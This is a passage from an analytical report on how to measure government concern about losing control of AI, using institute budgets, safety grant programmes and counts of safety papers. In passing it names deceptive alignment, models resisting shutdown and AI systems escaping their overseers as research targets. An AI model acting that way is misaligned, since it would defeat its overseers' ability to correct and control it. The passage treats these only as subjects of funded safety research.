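| EU AI Office | €46.5m, five years assumed | 54 | 11 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Singapore | S$50m, five years assumed | 39 | 7.8 | 13 | 1.31 |
| Canada | C$50m over five years | 36 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| Australia | A$29.9m, four years assumed | 20 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 0.18 |
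| US | $10m for 2024/25 | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The United States has the smallest announced total but ranks third by yearly sum, because its $10m covers one year while the other totals cover several. It ranks last by share of GDP. The EU ranks second by yearly sum, fifth by share of GDP and last per head. Singapore ranks fourth by yearly sum, second by share of GDP and first per head, though Britain regains first place per head if the extra £120m is counted.

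Some of these rankings depend on how many years each budget is assumed to cover. If Australia's A$29.9m covers two years, it spends $9.9m a year, more than Canada or Singapore. If the EU's €46.5m also covers two years, it spends $27m a year, or 6 cents per head, twice the American figure. The yearly sums in the table for the EU and the United States are close enough that an ordinary movement in exchange rates could reverse their order. Britain would still have the largest yearly sum in all of these cases.

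According to the Centre for Future Generations' survey, the British government made an initial investment of £100m in its institute and also promised to maintain the institute's yearly funding from 2024/25 until 2030. The survey's summary table lists the British entry as £100m, with funding secured until 2030. Dividing the £100m over six years would give about £17m a year, but this would be wrong because the £100m was not the total funding for that period.

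Share of GDP shows how much a country gives up to fund its institute, but it can overstate concern in small countries. Testing an AI model costs roughly the same whether a country has 6 million people or 340 million, so a small country that tests models has to spend more per head and a larger share of its GDP. Singapore's high position may therefore reflect its size more than its concern. An institute's yearly budget is a better guide to what it can do.

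We can infer little from these sums about how likely governments think a catastrophe is. In the spending model used earlier, where a catastrophe costs $10,000bn, a state that spends $322m purely to avert it must think its probability is at least about 0.009%. For $10m, the minimum is about 0.0003%. Either government could be far more worried than these minimums imply.

### What the money buys

Most public information about Britain's institute concerns model testing. According to DSIT's (2026) annual report for 2025/26, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. According to hey.paris's summary of some of the results, models succeeded at under 9% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, and their success rate on software engineering tasks rose from below 5% to over 40%.

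Results like these are relevant to loss of control, because a system that could break into computers and write its own software would be better able to escape its overseers. But a government that feared only human hackers would want the same results. According to the OECD, the institute researches both misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' aims. The £60m covers both, and the total doesn't show how much goes to each.

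Some of this work also benefits other countries. The British institute publishes Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, with over 100 ready-made evaluations. Australia can run those evaluations without having paid to develop them. Because it can free-ride in this way, an Australian government as worried as the British one could sensibly spend less.

Writing technical standards is another common task. Britain's AI minister said in an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, that the country's institute would have a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards (Narayan, 2026). A standard can require companies to test whether a model resists being shut down, but it can also help a country's exporters. The American centre's mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign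 governments, according to hey.paris, so some of its work on standards may serve trade as much as safety.

The Australian government has said more about which risks concern it. Its minister spoke of protecting Australians from malign uses of AI, but hey.paris quotes job advertisements that list loss-of-control scenarios alongside weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations and broader systemic risks. If the institute divided A$7.5m a year equally among those five areas, loss of control would get A$1.5m. The advertisements are better evidence than the speech that the government takes loss of control seriously, because it has to pay the people it hires.

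Other institutes do narrower or different work. Singapore's institute tests models and studies how to design them safely, but it also works on showing where AI-generated content came from, which has little to do with loss of control. Japan's studies how to design and carry out evaluations. The French centre was set up to develop new evaluations and run a regular testing campaign.

A government may also fund work on loss of control outside its safety institute. According to Professional Security, the British Budget that confirmed the institute's £120m also included £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents. The unit's purpose is closer to loss of control than much of the institute's testing, yet a comparison of institute budgets would leave it out. The package also had £165m for biosecurity, more than the institute's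 increase. Part of that will pay for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures, which a government might want even if it did not fear AI.

### Why a regulator's budget is different

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office doesn't fit that description because it enforces the AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations also concludes that it is not an AI safety institute. The office's original job was to deal with the Act, but the European Commission gave it an institute's duties when the international network was announced.

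A regulator can make developers test their models at their own expense, whereas an institute without legal powers has to test models itself or persuade developers to help. If a regulator with a budget of €10m requires ten companies to spend €5m each on evaluations, the result is €50m of safety work that doesn't appear in any public budget. An institute would need another €50m of public money to buy the same amount. The regulator's government may well be more worried than the institute's, since it has been willing to impose costs on companies that could complain or take their business elsewhere.

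The AI Office's budget can also overstate Europe's concern about loss of control. The office evaluates general-purpose models for systemic risk, but it also drafts codes of practice, and the Centre for Future Generations says the office has to balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of AI. Some of its €46.5m will pay for staff who do not evaluate dangerous models. The EU figure in the table could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of safety effort.

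Britain's budget may also become harder to compare. Narayan promised to legislate on AI "wherever necessary". If a new law required companies to submit models for testing, the government could get more safety work from the same £60m.

### Staff and access to models

A budget is of limited use to an institute that can't hire people who know how to test advanced AI. The Centre for Future Generations compared how quickly the early institutes recruited. Within 81 days, Britain's institute had hired researchers with at least 50 years of combined experience at leading AI laboratories. The American institute, which had $10m, took 74 days to appoint Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety. The AI Office had €46.5m but had not appointed a chief scientist or a head of its safety unit more than 104 days after its launch.

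The American appointment was more informative than the budget. Christiano works on making AI systems pursue what people intend, so hiring him was a sign that somebody in the American government took loss of control seriously. But hiring can be slow for reasons unrelated to concern. The EU had to staff an office with a much wider remit, and the survey looked at it in its first few months.

The British institute has since grown to over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT. Even if employing each one cost £200,000 a year, which is only a guess, 100 of them would take up £20m of the institute's £66m for 2025/26. The other £46m would be available for computing, grants, outside contractors and the rest of the staff. Two institutes with the same budget could therefore have very different numbers of people testing models.

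An institute also needs access to models, preferably before they are released, and developers generally don't charge for it. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it pre-release access to major new models. Several laboratories told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work. In its survey, the Centre calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that good staff can win access that a better-funded institute might not get.

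Public bodies can also receive computing power that doesn't pass through their budgets. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100m from the government and up to £200m in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. At face value, the companies' contribution could be twice the government's. The 2025 Spending Review also funded a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, the national computing facilities for AI research, Civil Service World reports. If the institute uses any of that capacity, its budget may not show the full cost.

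Access to models before release also depends heavily on geography. The United States and Britain have leading developers on their territory. Australia imports its models, and hey.paris points out that those its institute tests before they are used in Australia may already be on sale elsewhere. Even a deeply worried Australian government might find it hard to get access to a model before release.

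Staff numbers would be more useful if governments broke them down by subject. The figure Narayan gives for the British institute, over a hundred technical experts, includes people who test whether a model can help make a biological weapon as well as people who test whether it tries to evade oversight.

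## Public grants for safety research

Universities and non-profit laboratories also do safety research with public grants. Much of the money comes from research budgets that also fund medical imaging, faster chips and thousands of other subjects. An analyst can look for safety grants in official research statistics, search databases of individual grants, or add up the programmes that governments set up specifically for safety.

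### Official research statistics

Most rich countries collect statistics on research and development under the OECD's Frascati Manual, which sorts research by field and government research budgets by purpose. The fields include computer and information sciences, but not AI. The purposes include health, energy, defence and the general advancement of knowledge. A university grant for detecting deception in AI models would probably come under general advancement of knowledge, while a defence ministry's grant for the same work would come under defence. The statistics wouldn't show that either grant was related to AI.

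The totals are also too large for safety programmes to be noticeable in them. The Congressional Research Service calculates that President Trump's 2026 budget proposal included about $181.4bn for federal R&D. A $20m safety programme is about 0.01% of that.

The United States publishes separate figures for AI through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research. Agencies sort their computing research into 12 areas, including AI. NITRD defines "core" AI spending as research mainly about AI, and "crosscut" spending as the AI-related part of research in the other areas. Work on robots, for example, comes under robotics, and broad questions about how people interact with machines have their own area. Core AI includes security problems specific to AI, such as ways to exploit flaws in a system's goals.

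The latest figures are in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The council coordinates science policy across the federal government.

| Federal AI R&D, $m | 2024 | 2025 (estimate) | 2026 (request) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
| AI research in other areas | 1,674 | 1,834 | 989 |
| Total | 3,911 | 4,191 | 2,823 |

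None of the 12 areas is AI safety. The AI area has six points of focus, and the closest to safety is "Security and resilience of AI systems". It covers research on making AI systems easier to interpret, control and steer, which a government afraid of losing control would want. It also covers defences against AI-driven cyberattacks and tampering with models. NSTC doesn't give a sum for any of this, so the table doesn't show how much federal agencies spend on controlling AI.

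The wording also reveals little about priorities. The previous edition, NSTC's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024), listed ensuring "the safety and security of AI systems" as one of nine priorities for AI research, again without giving an amount. The 2026 edition, published under a new president, has "security and resilience" instead. Research on control and interpretability is still on the list, but an analyst who counted mentions of AI safety might conclude that the government had lost interest.

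The total for 2026 is a third lower than the estimate for 2025, but that isn't good evidence of a cut in safety research, because it compares a request with an estimate based on money that Congress had already provided. NSTC notes that funding in high-priority areas tends to end up higher than the request, and also attributes the fall to efforts to save money. Even the 2024 column, labeled "actual" in the supplement, shows final budget authority, not what agencies spent.

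The table also has gaps. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, takes part in NITRD but has no row of its own. NSTC mentions that IARPA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on TrojAI, a project to detect hidden attacks in AI systems, but the budget tables don't show its cost. NIST, which houses the American safety institute, has a row showing a request of $47.8m for core AI in 2026, but the table doesn't break this figure down.

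Comparisons over time also need care. NITRD describes its earlier AI figures as non-defence spending, though they include some defence offices. The 2024 total is $2,978m in those figures and $3,911m in the newer table, where the Department of War and its research agency, DARPA, account for about $806m. Comparing the old figure for 2024 with the new one for 2025 would show AI research spending growing by 41% in a year, rather than the 7% shown by the new figures alone.

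### Searching databases of grants

Many public funders publish the titles and summaries of their grants, and an analyst can search these for work on safety. The results depend heavily on the search terms. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), told applicants to begin their titles with "SLES:". A search for "SLES" should therefore find most of the programme's grants and little else, but it will miss any safety research that NSF funds in other ways.

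Searching for more general terms works less well. All 11 projects that NSF lists as winning grants under the programme have "safe" or "safety" in their titles, but searching NSF's whole database for those words would also return research on food, bridges and laboratories. Only one title contains "AI safety", and none contains "alignment", although the summary of one project, led by the University of California, Los Angeles, mentions aligning AI systems with human values.

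British grants can have the opposite problem. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes three projects in detail. None has "safe" or "safety" in its title, so a search that found all 11 American projects would miss them. One is called "Precision optimisation and symmetry breaking for improving AI predictability".

The same word can also mean different things in different grants. DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception dealt with attackers who fool an AI system by manipulating its inputs. Someone searching for research on AI systems that deceive their overseers could easily include it by mistake.

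An analyst can instead train a classifier, a program that uses each grant's summary to label it as AI safety or not. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 grants in a database are about AI safety. The classifier tags 45 of those, but also wrongly tags 1% of the others, or about 100 grants. Fewer than a third of the tagged grants are about AI safety, even though the classifier labeled about 99% of all grants correctly.

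The errors can distort funding totals more than grant counts, because grants vary so much in size. The 11 NSF grants total $10.9m. If the classifier wrongly tagged a single $20m grant to a research centre, that error would be larger than all 11 combined. The largest grants are therefore worth checking by hand, even if there are too many small ones to read.

### Named programmes in the United States

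Counting named safety programmes avoids much of the work of classifying projects, because the funder has already decided which ones count as safety research. But funders define safety research differently, and the total leaves out safety projects supported by general research funds.

NSF planned to spend $20m on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, half in the 2023 financial year and half in 2024. It offered up to $800,000 for projects of up to three years and up to $1.5m for projects of up to four. NSF wanted applicants to develop systems with strong evidence of safety, including against silent failures such as "competently achieving unintended objectives". It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, and proposals that would make systems safer mainly by improving their ordinary performance.

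The 11 projects show how broad that definition was. Researchers at Princeton are building a monitor that can intervene when a robot or self-driving car is about to do something unsafe. A team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley is working on electricity systems, and another at the University of Virginia is stress-testing software for autonomous vehicles. A Harvard project seeks mathematical assurance that generative AI will behave as intended. The $10.9m includes all of these projects, whether or not they have any bearing on loss of control.

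Open Philanthropy, a private American funder worried about risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5m grant to NSF for projects in the programme. If the planned $20m included that grant, the federal government was putting in at most $15m. The private money also weakens the programme as evidence of official concern, because NSF might have started a smaller programme, or none, without it.

NSF now lists its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* programme as archived, so it is no longer taking applications. But grants from the second deadline, in January 2024, could last up to four years, so researchers may still be spending the money in 2026. An analyst would record nothing for 2026 if they counted grants in the year of the award, but a few million dollars if they spread them over their full term.

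A newer programme, AI Forge, has just started. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead research on AI interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with NSF and the American safety institute. In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies to help choose the research problems (DARPA, 2026). In June it announced the programme, and NSF said a non-profit would run a research forum from the summer.

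GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a page on the forum's website, listed 129 participating institutions in August 2026, but no open challenges or active projects. The sums are also unclear, though Granted AI, a company that helps people apply for grants, expects projects to receive between $750,000 and $3m and to last up to a year. At that rate, ten projects would cost between $7.5m and $30m. So far AI Forge is better evidence of a plan than of spending, although its yearly budget could exceed that of NSF's earlier programme if it funds several projects a year.

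DARPA's AI Forge covers control, which NSF's call did not mention by name, and robustness against adversaries, which NSF's call excluded. Its stated purpose is national security. The *AI Forge* (2026) announcement argues that companies neglect some of the most important problems because solving them has no immediate commercial use. That is a good reason for public funding, and a government afraid of losing control might well give it. But the *AI Forge* page also presents the research as a way to help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster, which a government without that fear would want too.

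### Britain, Canada and the EU

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is one of the largest of several British programmes. It began in 2024 with a planned total budget of £59m and aimed to use mathematical models and proofs to guarantee that AI systems stay within safe limits.

The AI Security Institute also makes grants. Its £5m Challenge Fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Turner, in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*, reports that the fund covers AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, and is also meant to raise public confidence and encourage businesses to adopt AI. An earlier scheme, described in UK AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, was for research on the systems and infrastructure in which AI models operate, because the institute had until then concentrated on the models.

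The Alignment Project addresses loss of control more directly than these two schemes do. In its call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI asked how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try.

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15m. By February 2026, new partners had brought the total to £27m. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full applications and chose 60 projects. The researchers come from mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as computer science.

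In February the institute described the £27m as the total funding available. On its programme page, also called *The Alignment Project*, it now says that it awarded more than £27m to over 60 projects in the first round. Dividing £27m by 60 gives £450,000 per project. This is within the £50,000 to £1m range that the institute offered, so the average doesn't show whether it has committed all the money.

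The UK government said in February that a second round of grants was due to open, and UK AISI told researchers to expect it that summer. According to the programme page, applications are now closed and the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A forecast that counted on a second round would have been too high. The change may not mean that the government became less worried, since the Treasury promised the institute an extra £120m that autumn. The institute may have preferred to fund its own staff or a different kind of grant.

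Canada runs its programme through CIFAR, a research organisation that manages much of the research for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The programme's grants therefore overlap with the institute's budget, so adding the two would count some money twice.

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, funds work on "trustworthy AI" by inviting proposals from groups of universities and companies, often from several countries. A 2021 call for proposals covered verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency. Counting the call's whole budget as safety research would include projects to make AI use less electricity. An analyst would have to read the individual projects and then decide whether to credit the money to the EU, to the governments that paid into its budget or to the countries where the researchers work.

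### Whose money is in the Alignment Project?

The British government is only one of the funders of the Alignment Project, which people commonly describe as British. The programme page lists 16 funders, including the institute itself and two other British public bodies, ARIA and the research funding agency UKRI. Canada's safety institute, an Australian government department and CIFAR also contribute. The remaining ten are companies, charities and private funds, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences.

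UK AISI says that £5.6m of the £27m came from OpenAI, but gives no figures for the other funders. Some of the support isn't cash. Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that Amazon's cloud business promised free computing credits. Credits are useful to researchers, but their face value may be much higher than Amazon's cost of providing them.

The amount that counts as British depends on the analyst's rule. The last column below fills the gaps with an invented example, in which British public bodies paid £12m, Canada and Australia £3m, OpenAI £5.6m and everyone else £6.4m, and researchers in Britain received £9m.

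| What counts as British | From published figures | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fund, because a British institute runs it | £27m | £27m |
| The whole fund except OpenAI's money | £21.4m | £21.4m |
| Money from British public bodies | Unknown, at most £21.4m | £12m |
| Grants to researchers in Britain | Unknown | £9m |

In the example, the British figure is three times as high under one rule as under another. The difference between funding research and hosting it is also large in practice. The UK government says the 60 projects are spread over eight countries. UK AISI describes three of them in detail, and all three are led by teams based abroad. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is building an AI system that judges the reliability of information and has little ability to act on its own. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems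 under control. Physicists at Stanford are testing an AI training method with more predictable results.

The money from British public bodies is the best measure of how worried the British government is, because that is what the government gave up. Running the fund is also some evidence of concern, since officials had to choose the subject, recruit partners and assess hundreds of applications. But if Canada pays a Canadian university, Britain gives up very little beyond its officials' time.

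The choice of rule also matters when comparing countries, because mixing rules counts some grants twice. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reports that two projects by its researchers won money from CIFAR's safety programme as part of the Alignment Project. If one of these grants were worth £400,000, an analyst who credited Britain with the whole Alignment Project and Canada with everything CIFAR spends would count it twice and overstate the world total by £400,000.

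Money can also be counted twice within one country. Britain's institute had a planned budget of £66m for 2025/26, and adding the Alignment Project's £27m gives £93m. Suppose, as an invented example, that the £27m included £8m from the institute's own budget, £4m from UKRI and ARIA, and £15m from other governments, companies and charities. The £93m would then count the £8m twice and include £15m that was not British public money. British public funding for the institute and the project would be £70m, which is the institute's £66m plus the £4m from UKRI and ARIA.

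Even £70m may be too high for a single year, since the grants could pay for work over several years. Adding ARIA's whole safety budget would also double-count any money ARIA had taken from it for the Alignment Project. To avoid both problems, an analyst can start with what each public body spends in a given year and subtract any money it receives from others or passes on to another body already in the total.

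## Counting safety papers by country

Much of the research that governments and others fund is published as papers, which are easier to compare across countries than grants because the same databases cover most of the world. The best-known count of AI safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of CSET, the Georgetown research centre. ETO publishes the count in its Research Almanac, a website of figures on research in AI and biology.

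Open Philanthropy, which wants more safety research, has indirectly supported the count. It has given CSET over $100m, according to Semafor. But other researchers can check ETO's work. Its open dataset gives the safety label for individual papers in OpenAlex, a public database, according to the dataset's *Documentation*.

The count starts with a corpus of over 280 million scholarly articles that ETO merges from five sources. One model picks out the articles about AI, and a second picks out those about AI safety. Both work from English titles and abstracts, so a paper written in Chinese can count only if it has an English abstract. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that many Chinese journals are also missing from the sources. ETO used to cover them better, but it has lost access to much of the data.

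ETO defines safety research very broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes alignment and the monitoring and control of AI systems, but also bias, explainability, robustness to noisy data, and user training. Studies of whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether a car's vision system can cope with snow would both count. Research agendas don't count, nor does most work on privacy or policy. ETO calls the definition "broad by design" and warns readers who care mainly about longer-term dangers that its figures may not cover the same research they have in mind.

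The breadth of the definition affects the ranking of countries as well as the total. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, counts 389 papers with American authors, 79 with British and 60 with Chinese. In ETO's wider count, China has nearly three times as many papers as Britain. A definition that gave more weight to bias would make Britain look more concerned about safety, although bias has little to do with losing control of AI.

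### The current figures

The latest edition of the Almanac, from 2026, covers papers published from 2019 to 2024. An article counts as highly cited if it is among the 10% most cited in its year of publication.

| Country | Safety papers | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Highly cited papers | Share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
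| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| UK | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |

The United States leads on both measures, but Chinese safety papers are almost as likely as American ones to be highly cited. About 14% of each country's papers are highly cited, compared with 4% of India's.

China has also caught up more than the six-year totals show. If output grew at a steady rate in both countries, the United States went from about 1,500 papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, while China went from about 460 to 2,100. The American lead would then have shrunk from more than 3 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. Actual growth will have been less steady, and the counts for the last two years may be incomplete because new papers take time to reach the database.

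Safety is a small part of AI research everywhere. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put it at about 2% of all AI papers in 2025. The shares and counts in the current tables work out to about 3%, or roughly 56,000 safety papers out of 1.85 million AI papers.

None of these figures include unpublished research. In its 2024 article on ETO's count, Semafor argued that big technology companies had been publishing less since ChatGPT came out and keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. A country whose companies do a lot of unpublished safety work would rank too low.

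### How reliable is the safety label?

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and decided whether each was about AI safety. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of these articles, and their labels matched ETO's only 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, mostly based on keywords, used them to roughly label a larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those labels.

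In ETO's test, 73% of the papers the classifier tagged as safety research really were (its precision), and it found 80% of the real safety papers (its recall). *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports higher precision for ETO's cybersecurity classifier (80%) and chip design classifier (86%).

Precision may be lower across the whole corpus than in the test. ETO had picked many of the labelled articles because they looked relevant to safety, and its published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety. Only 2% or 3% of AI papers in general are, so false positives matter more, as they do in searches for safety grants.

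Suppose 2% of AI papers are about safety, and the classifier tags 80% of them but also wrongly tags 1% of the other papers. Out of 10,000 AI papers, it tags 160 of the 200 safety papers and 98 of the 9,800 others. The measured share is therefore 258 out of 10,000, or about 2.6%, instead of 2%. Precision is 160 out of 258, or about 62%.

These errors also make countries look more alike than they are. Suppose safety makes up 5% of one country's AI papers and 1% of another's. With the same error rates, the classifier would tag 5% of the first country's papers and 1.8% of the second's. The fivefold difference would appear to be less than threefold, because more than half of the second country's tagged papers would be mistakes.

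The classifier may also have more trouble recognising papers that describe newer problems in newer terms, because ETO built its safety rules around the vocabulary in use by 2023. Aiken and colleagues warn that keyword searches can become outdated. If researchers in one country adopt new terms sooner than others, the classifier will undercount that country's recent work.

### Why America's share fell

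America's share of safety papers has almost halved over three editions of the Almanac. The 2024 figures come from ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*.

| Edition | Years covered | Safety papers | US share | China's share | US share of highly cited | China's share of highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2025 | 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
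| 2026 | 2019–2024 | 56,000 (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

A decline in the American column could mean that the United States is losing interest in AI safety, but a country's share can also fall because other countries are publishing more or because ETO has changed its data.

Missing affiliations probably explain much of the fall from 40% to 30%. A paper with no known country still counts towards the world total, so it lowers every country's share. The 2025 edition had 15,000 more safety papers than the one before. Going by ETO's percentages, only about 5,700 of these came from the United States, China and Europe, which leaves 9,300. India, Canada, Australia and Japan are the largest producers outside those three, and together they have only 5,930 papers over six years in the current table. Many of the 9,300 must therefore have come from smaller producers or had no country attached,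 and the second seems more likely for most of them.

One way to allow for this is to count only the papers credited to the United States, China or Europe. The American share of these fell from 56% to 50% between the first two editions, a drop of about a tenth, whereas the American share of the world total fell by a quarter.

The fall from 30% to 21% has a different cause. The 2025 edition implies about 13,500 American safety papers, and the 2026 edition has 11,829. The change of period from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024 can't explain this drop. It replaced an early year with a recent one while American output was rising, so the count should have gone up.

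The most likely reason is that in 2025 ETO rebuilt the system that links authors to organisations and countries. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* says this added more than 3.5 million country affiliations, corrected others, and lowered some publication counts. ETO also dropped Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7% of its publications. It found the loss was fairly even across regions, so this shouldn't have lowered the US count in particular. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* confirms that the 2026 edition uses the new affiliation data.

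Some of the fall is real, at least relative to China. The ratio of American to Chinese safety papers fell from 3.3 in the 2024 edition to 1.7 in the 2026 edition. If the growth rates in the current table also held before 2019, the new data would give about 9,700 American and 3,700 Chinese papers for 2017–2022, a ratio of 2.6. On this rough estimate, corrections to the data account for a little under half of the fall in the ratio, and faster Chinese growth accounts for the rest.

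The classifier seems to have played a smaller part, since ETO's list of major changes doesn't mention a new safety classifier. It could still have had some effect, because the papers it tags by mistake probably resemble AI papers in general. America's share of all AI papers has also fallen, from 18% for 2017–2022, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, to 14% in the current edition.

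Safety makes up a growing share of American researchers' AI papers. Their safety papers grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, while their AI papers as a whole grew by 35%.

### The specialisation index

China publishes far more AI papers than Britain, so it would probably publish more safety papers even if its researchers cared less about safety. The specialisation index allows for this. It divides a country's share of the world's safety papers by its share of the world's AI papers:

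index = (country's safety papers ÷ world safety papers) ÷ (country's AI papers ÷ world AI papers)

An index of 1 means that safety makes up the same share of the country's AI research as of the world's. The figures below use ETO's totals for all AI papers from 2019 to 2024 and the implied world totals of 56,000 safety papers and 1.85 million AI papers.

| Country | AI papers | Safety papers | Safety as % of AI papers | Specialisation index |
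|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 261,681 | 11,829 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| UK | 77,219 | 2,471 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| China | 459,932 | 6,772 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The British figure could be from 1.0 to 1.1 because ETO rounds the shares used to calculate the world totals. The comparison between the United States and China is more certain because it doesn't depend on those totals. Safety makes up three times as large a share of AI papers in the United States as in China.

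The real gap may be wider because the classifier makes errors. If it finds 80% of safety papers and wrongly tags 0.5% of the rest, the true shares are about 5.1% for the United States and 1.2% for China, or roughly four to one. If it wrongly tags 1%, the shares are about 4.5% and 0.6%, or more than seven to one. China's figure is more sensitive because so few of its papers get the safety label.

The gap has been narrowing, though. China published 4.65 times as many safety papers in 2024 as in 2019, and 2.19 times as many AI papers overall. So safety's share of its AI research more than doubled, while in the United States that share rose by about a quarter.

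The index does not directly measure worry. The United States also has 21% of the world's papers on AI in medicine and China has 15%, according to ETO's announcement of the 2026 edition. That gives them indices of 1.5 and 0.6, almost the same as for safety. For research on autonomy, which includes self-driving cars, the indices are 1.3 and 0.8. The medical figures are not evidence that the American government fears disease more than the Chinese government does. American researchers seem to be overrepresented in several applied subjects, and safety may just be one of them.

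The index also depends on research that has nothing to do with safety. If China published 100,000 more papers on using AI to inspect crops, its index would fall, even if the amount of safety research it did and its government's level of worry stayed the same.

Another database could give a very different total for AI papers. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024 alone, more than half of ETO's total for six years. That count comes from a white paper by two Shanghai institutions and a unit of the publisher Springer Nature. Dividing ETO's safety papers by a total from another source would therefore produce a meaningless index. Both numbers have to come from the same database, with the same rules about language and what counts as AI.

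Including papers published only in Chinese would change the index if they were more or less likely to be about safety than China's English-language papers. Researchers who want to join an international debate about alignment have a reason to publish in English that an engineer testing a factory robot may lack. If so, ETO's figures make China look more specialised in safety than it is. But work on the Chinese government's own safety rules could easily appear only in Chinese, which would have the opposite effect.

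### Papers that belong to several countries

ETO credits a paper to every country where at least one author works. If two authors at the University of Texas write a paper with one at the University of Tokyo, the United States and Japan each get credit for one paper. ETO's *Documentation* for the Almanac explains that the author's nationality doesn't matter. If a professor from Chicago takes a job in Tokyo, her papers count for Japan from then on.

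This method is called whole counting. Fractional counting divides each paper among its authors' countries, so the Texas and Tokyo paper might count as two-thirds American and one-third Japanese. Suppose Americans wrote 50 of 100 safety papers, Chinese researchers wrote 20, and the other 30 each have one American and one Chinese author. Whole counting gives the United States 80 papers and China 50, a total of 130. Fractional counting gives them 65 and 35. America's lead is 1.6 to one under whole counting and almost 1.9 to one under fractional counting, because joint papers make up a larger part of China's total.

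American and Chinese researchers often write AI safety papers together, so adding the two countries' totals in ETO's table would count those papers twice. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American safety researchers and has stayed ahead since. Even so, most American safety papers have no foreign co-authors.

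Some studies credit only the first author's country, which can change the ranking. In *Whose fairness?*, Britain leads China by 79 papers to 60 under whole counting, which credits every author's country, but China leads by 51 to 47 when only first authors count. Concordia AI, which tracks safety research in China, counts papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially.

Fractional counting also avoids double-counting in studies of AI research as a whole. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) uses it and finds that China had nearly 36% of the world's AI papers in 2025. ETO's figure for 2019–2024 is 25%. The two figures differ in years, database and counting rule, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the counting rule matters. An analyst could measure the rule's effect by applying both rules to the same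 papers.

Neither rule is clearly right for judging a government's concern. A paper by researchers in Beijing and California might exist because one government paid for it, because both did, or because the researchers were friends from graduate school who wanted to work together.

### Who paid?

To infer a government's concerns from its country's papers, we need to know who paid for the research. ETO's tables include papers by companies as well as universities. In the current edition, Microsoft has 326 safety papers, Tencent has 162, and Bosch, which makes car parts, has 93. Bosch has commercial reasons to want a reliable braking system, whatever the German government thinks about AI escaping human control.

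Many papers name their funders in an acknowledgements section. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used these sections to identify the funders of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They got the names from Scopus, a database that extracts funders' names from papers. They checked the common names by hand to separate companies from public bodies and charities, merged different spellings of the same company, and used software to match the rarer names against the resulting list.

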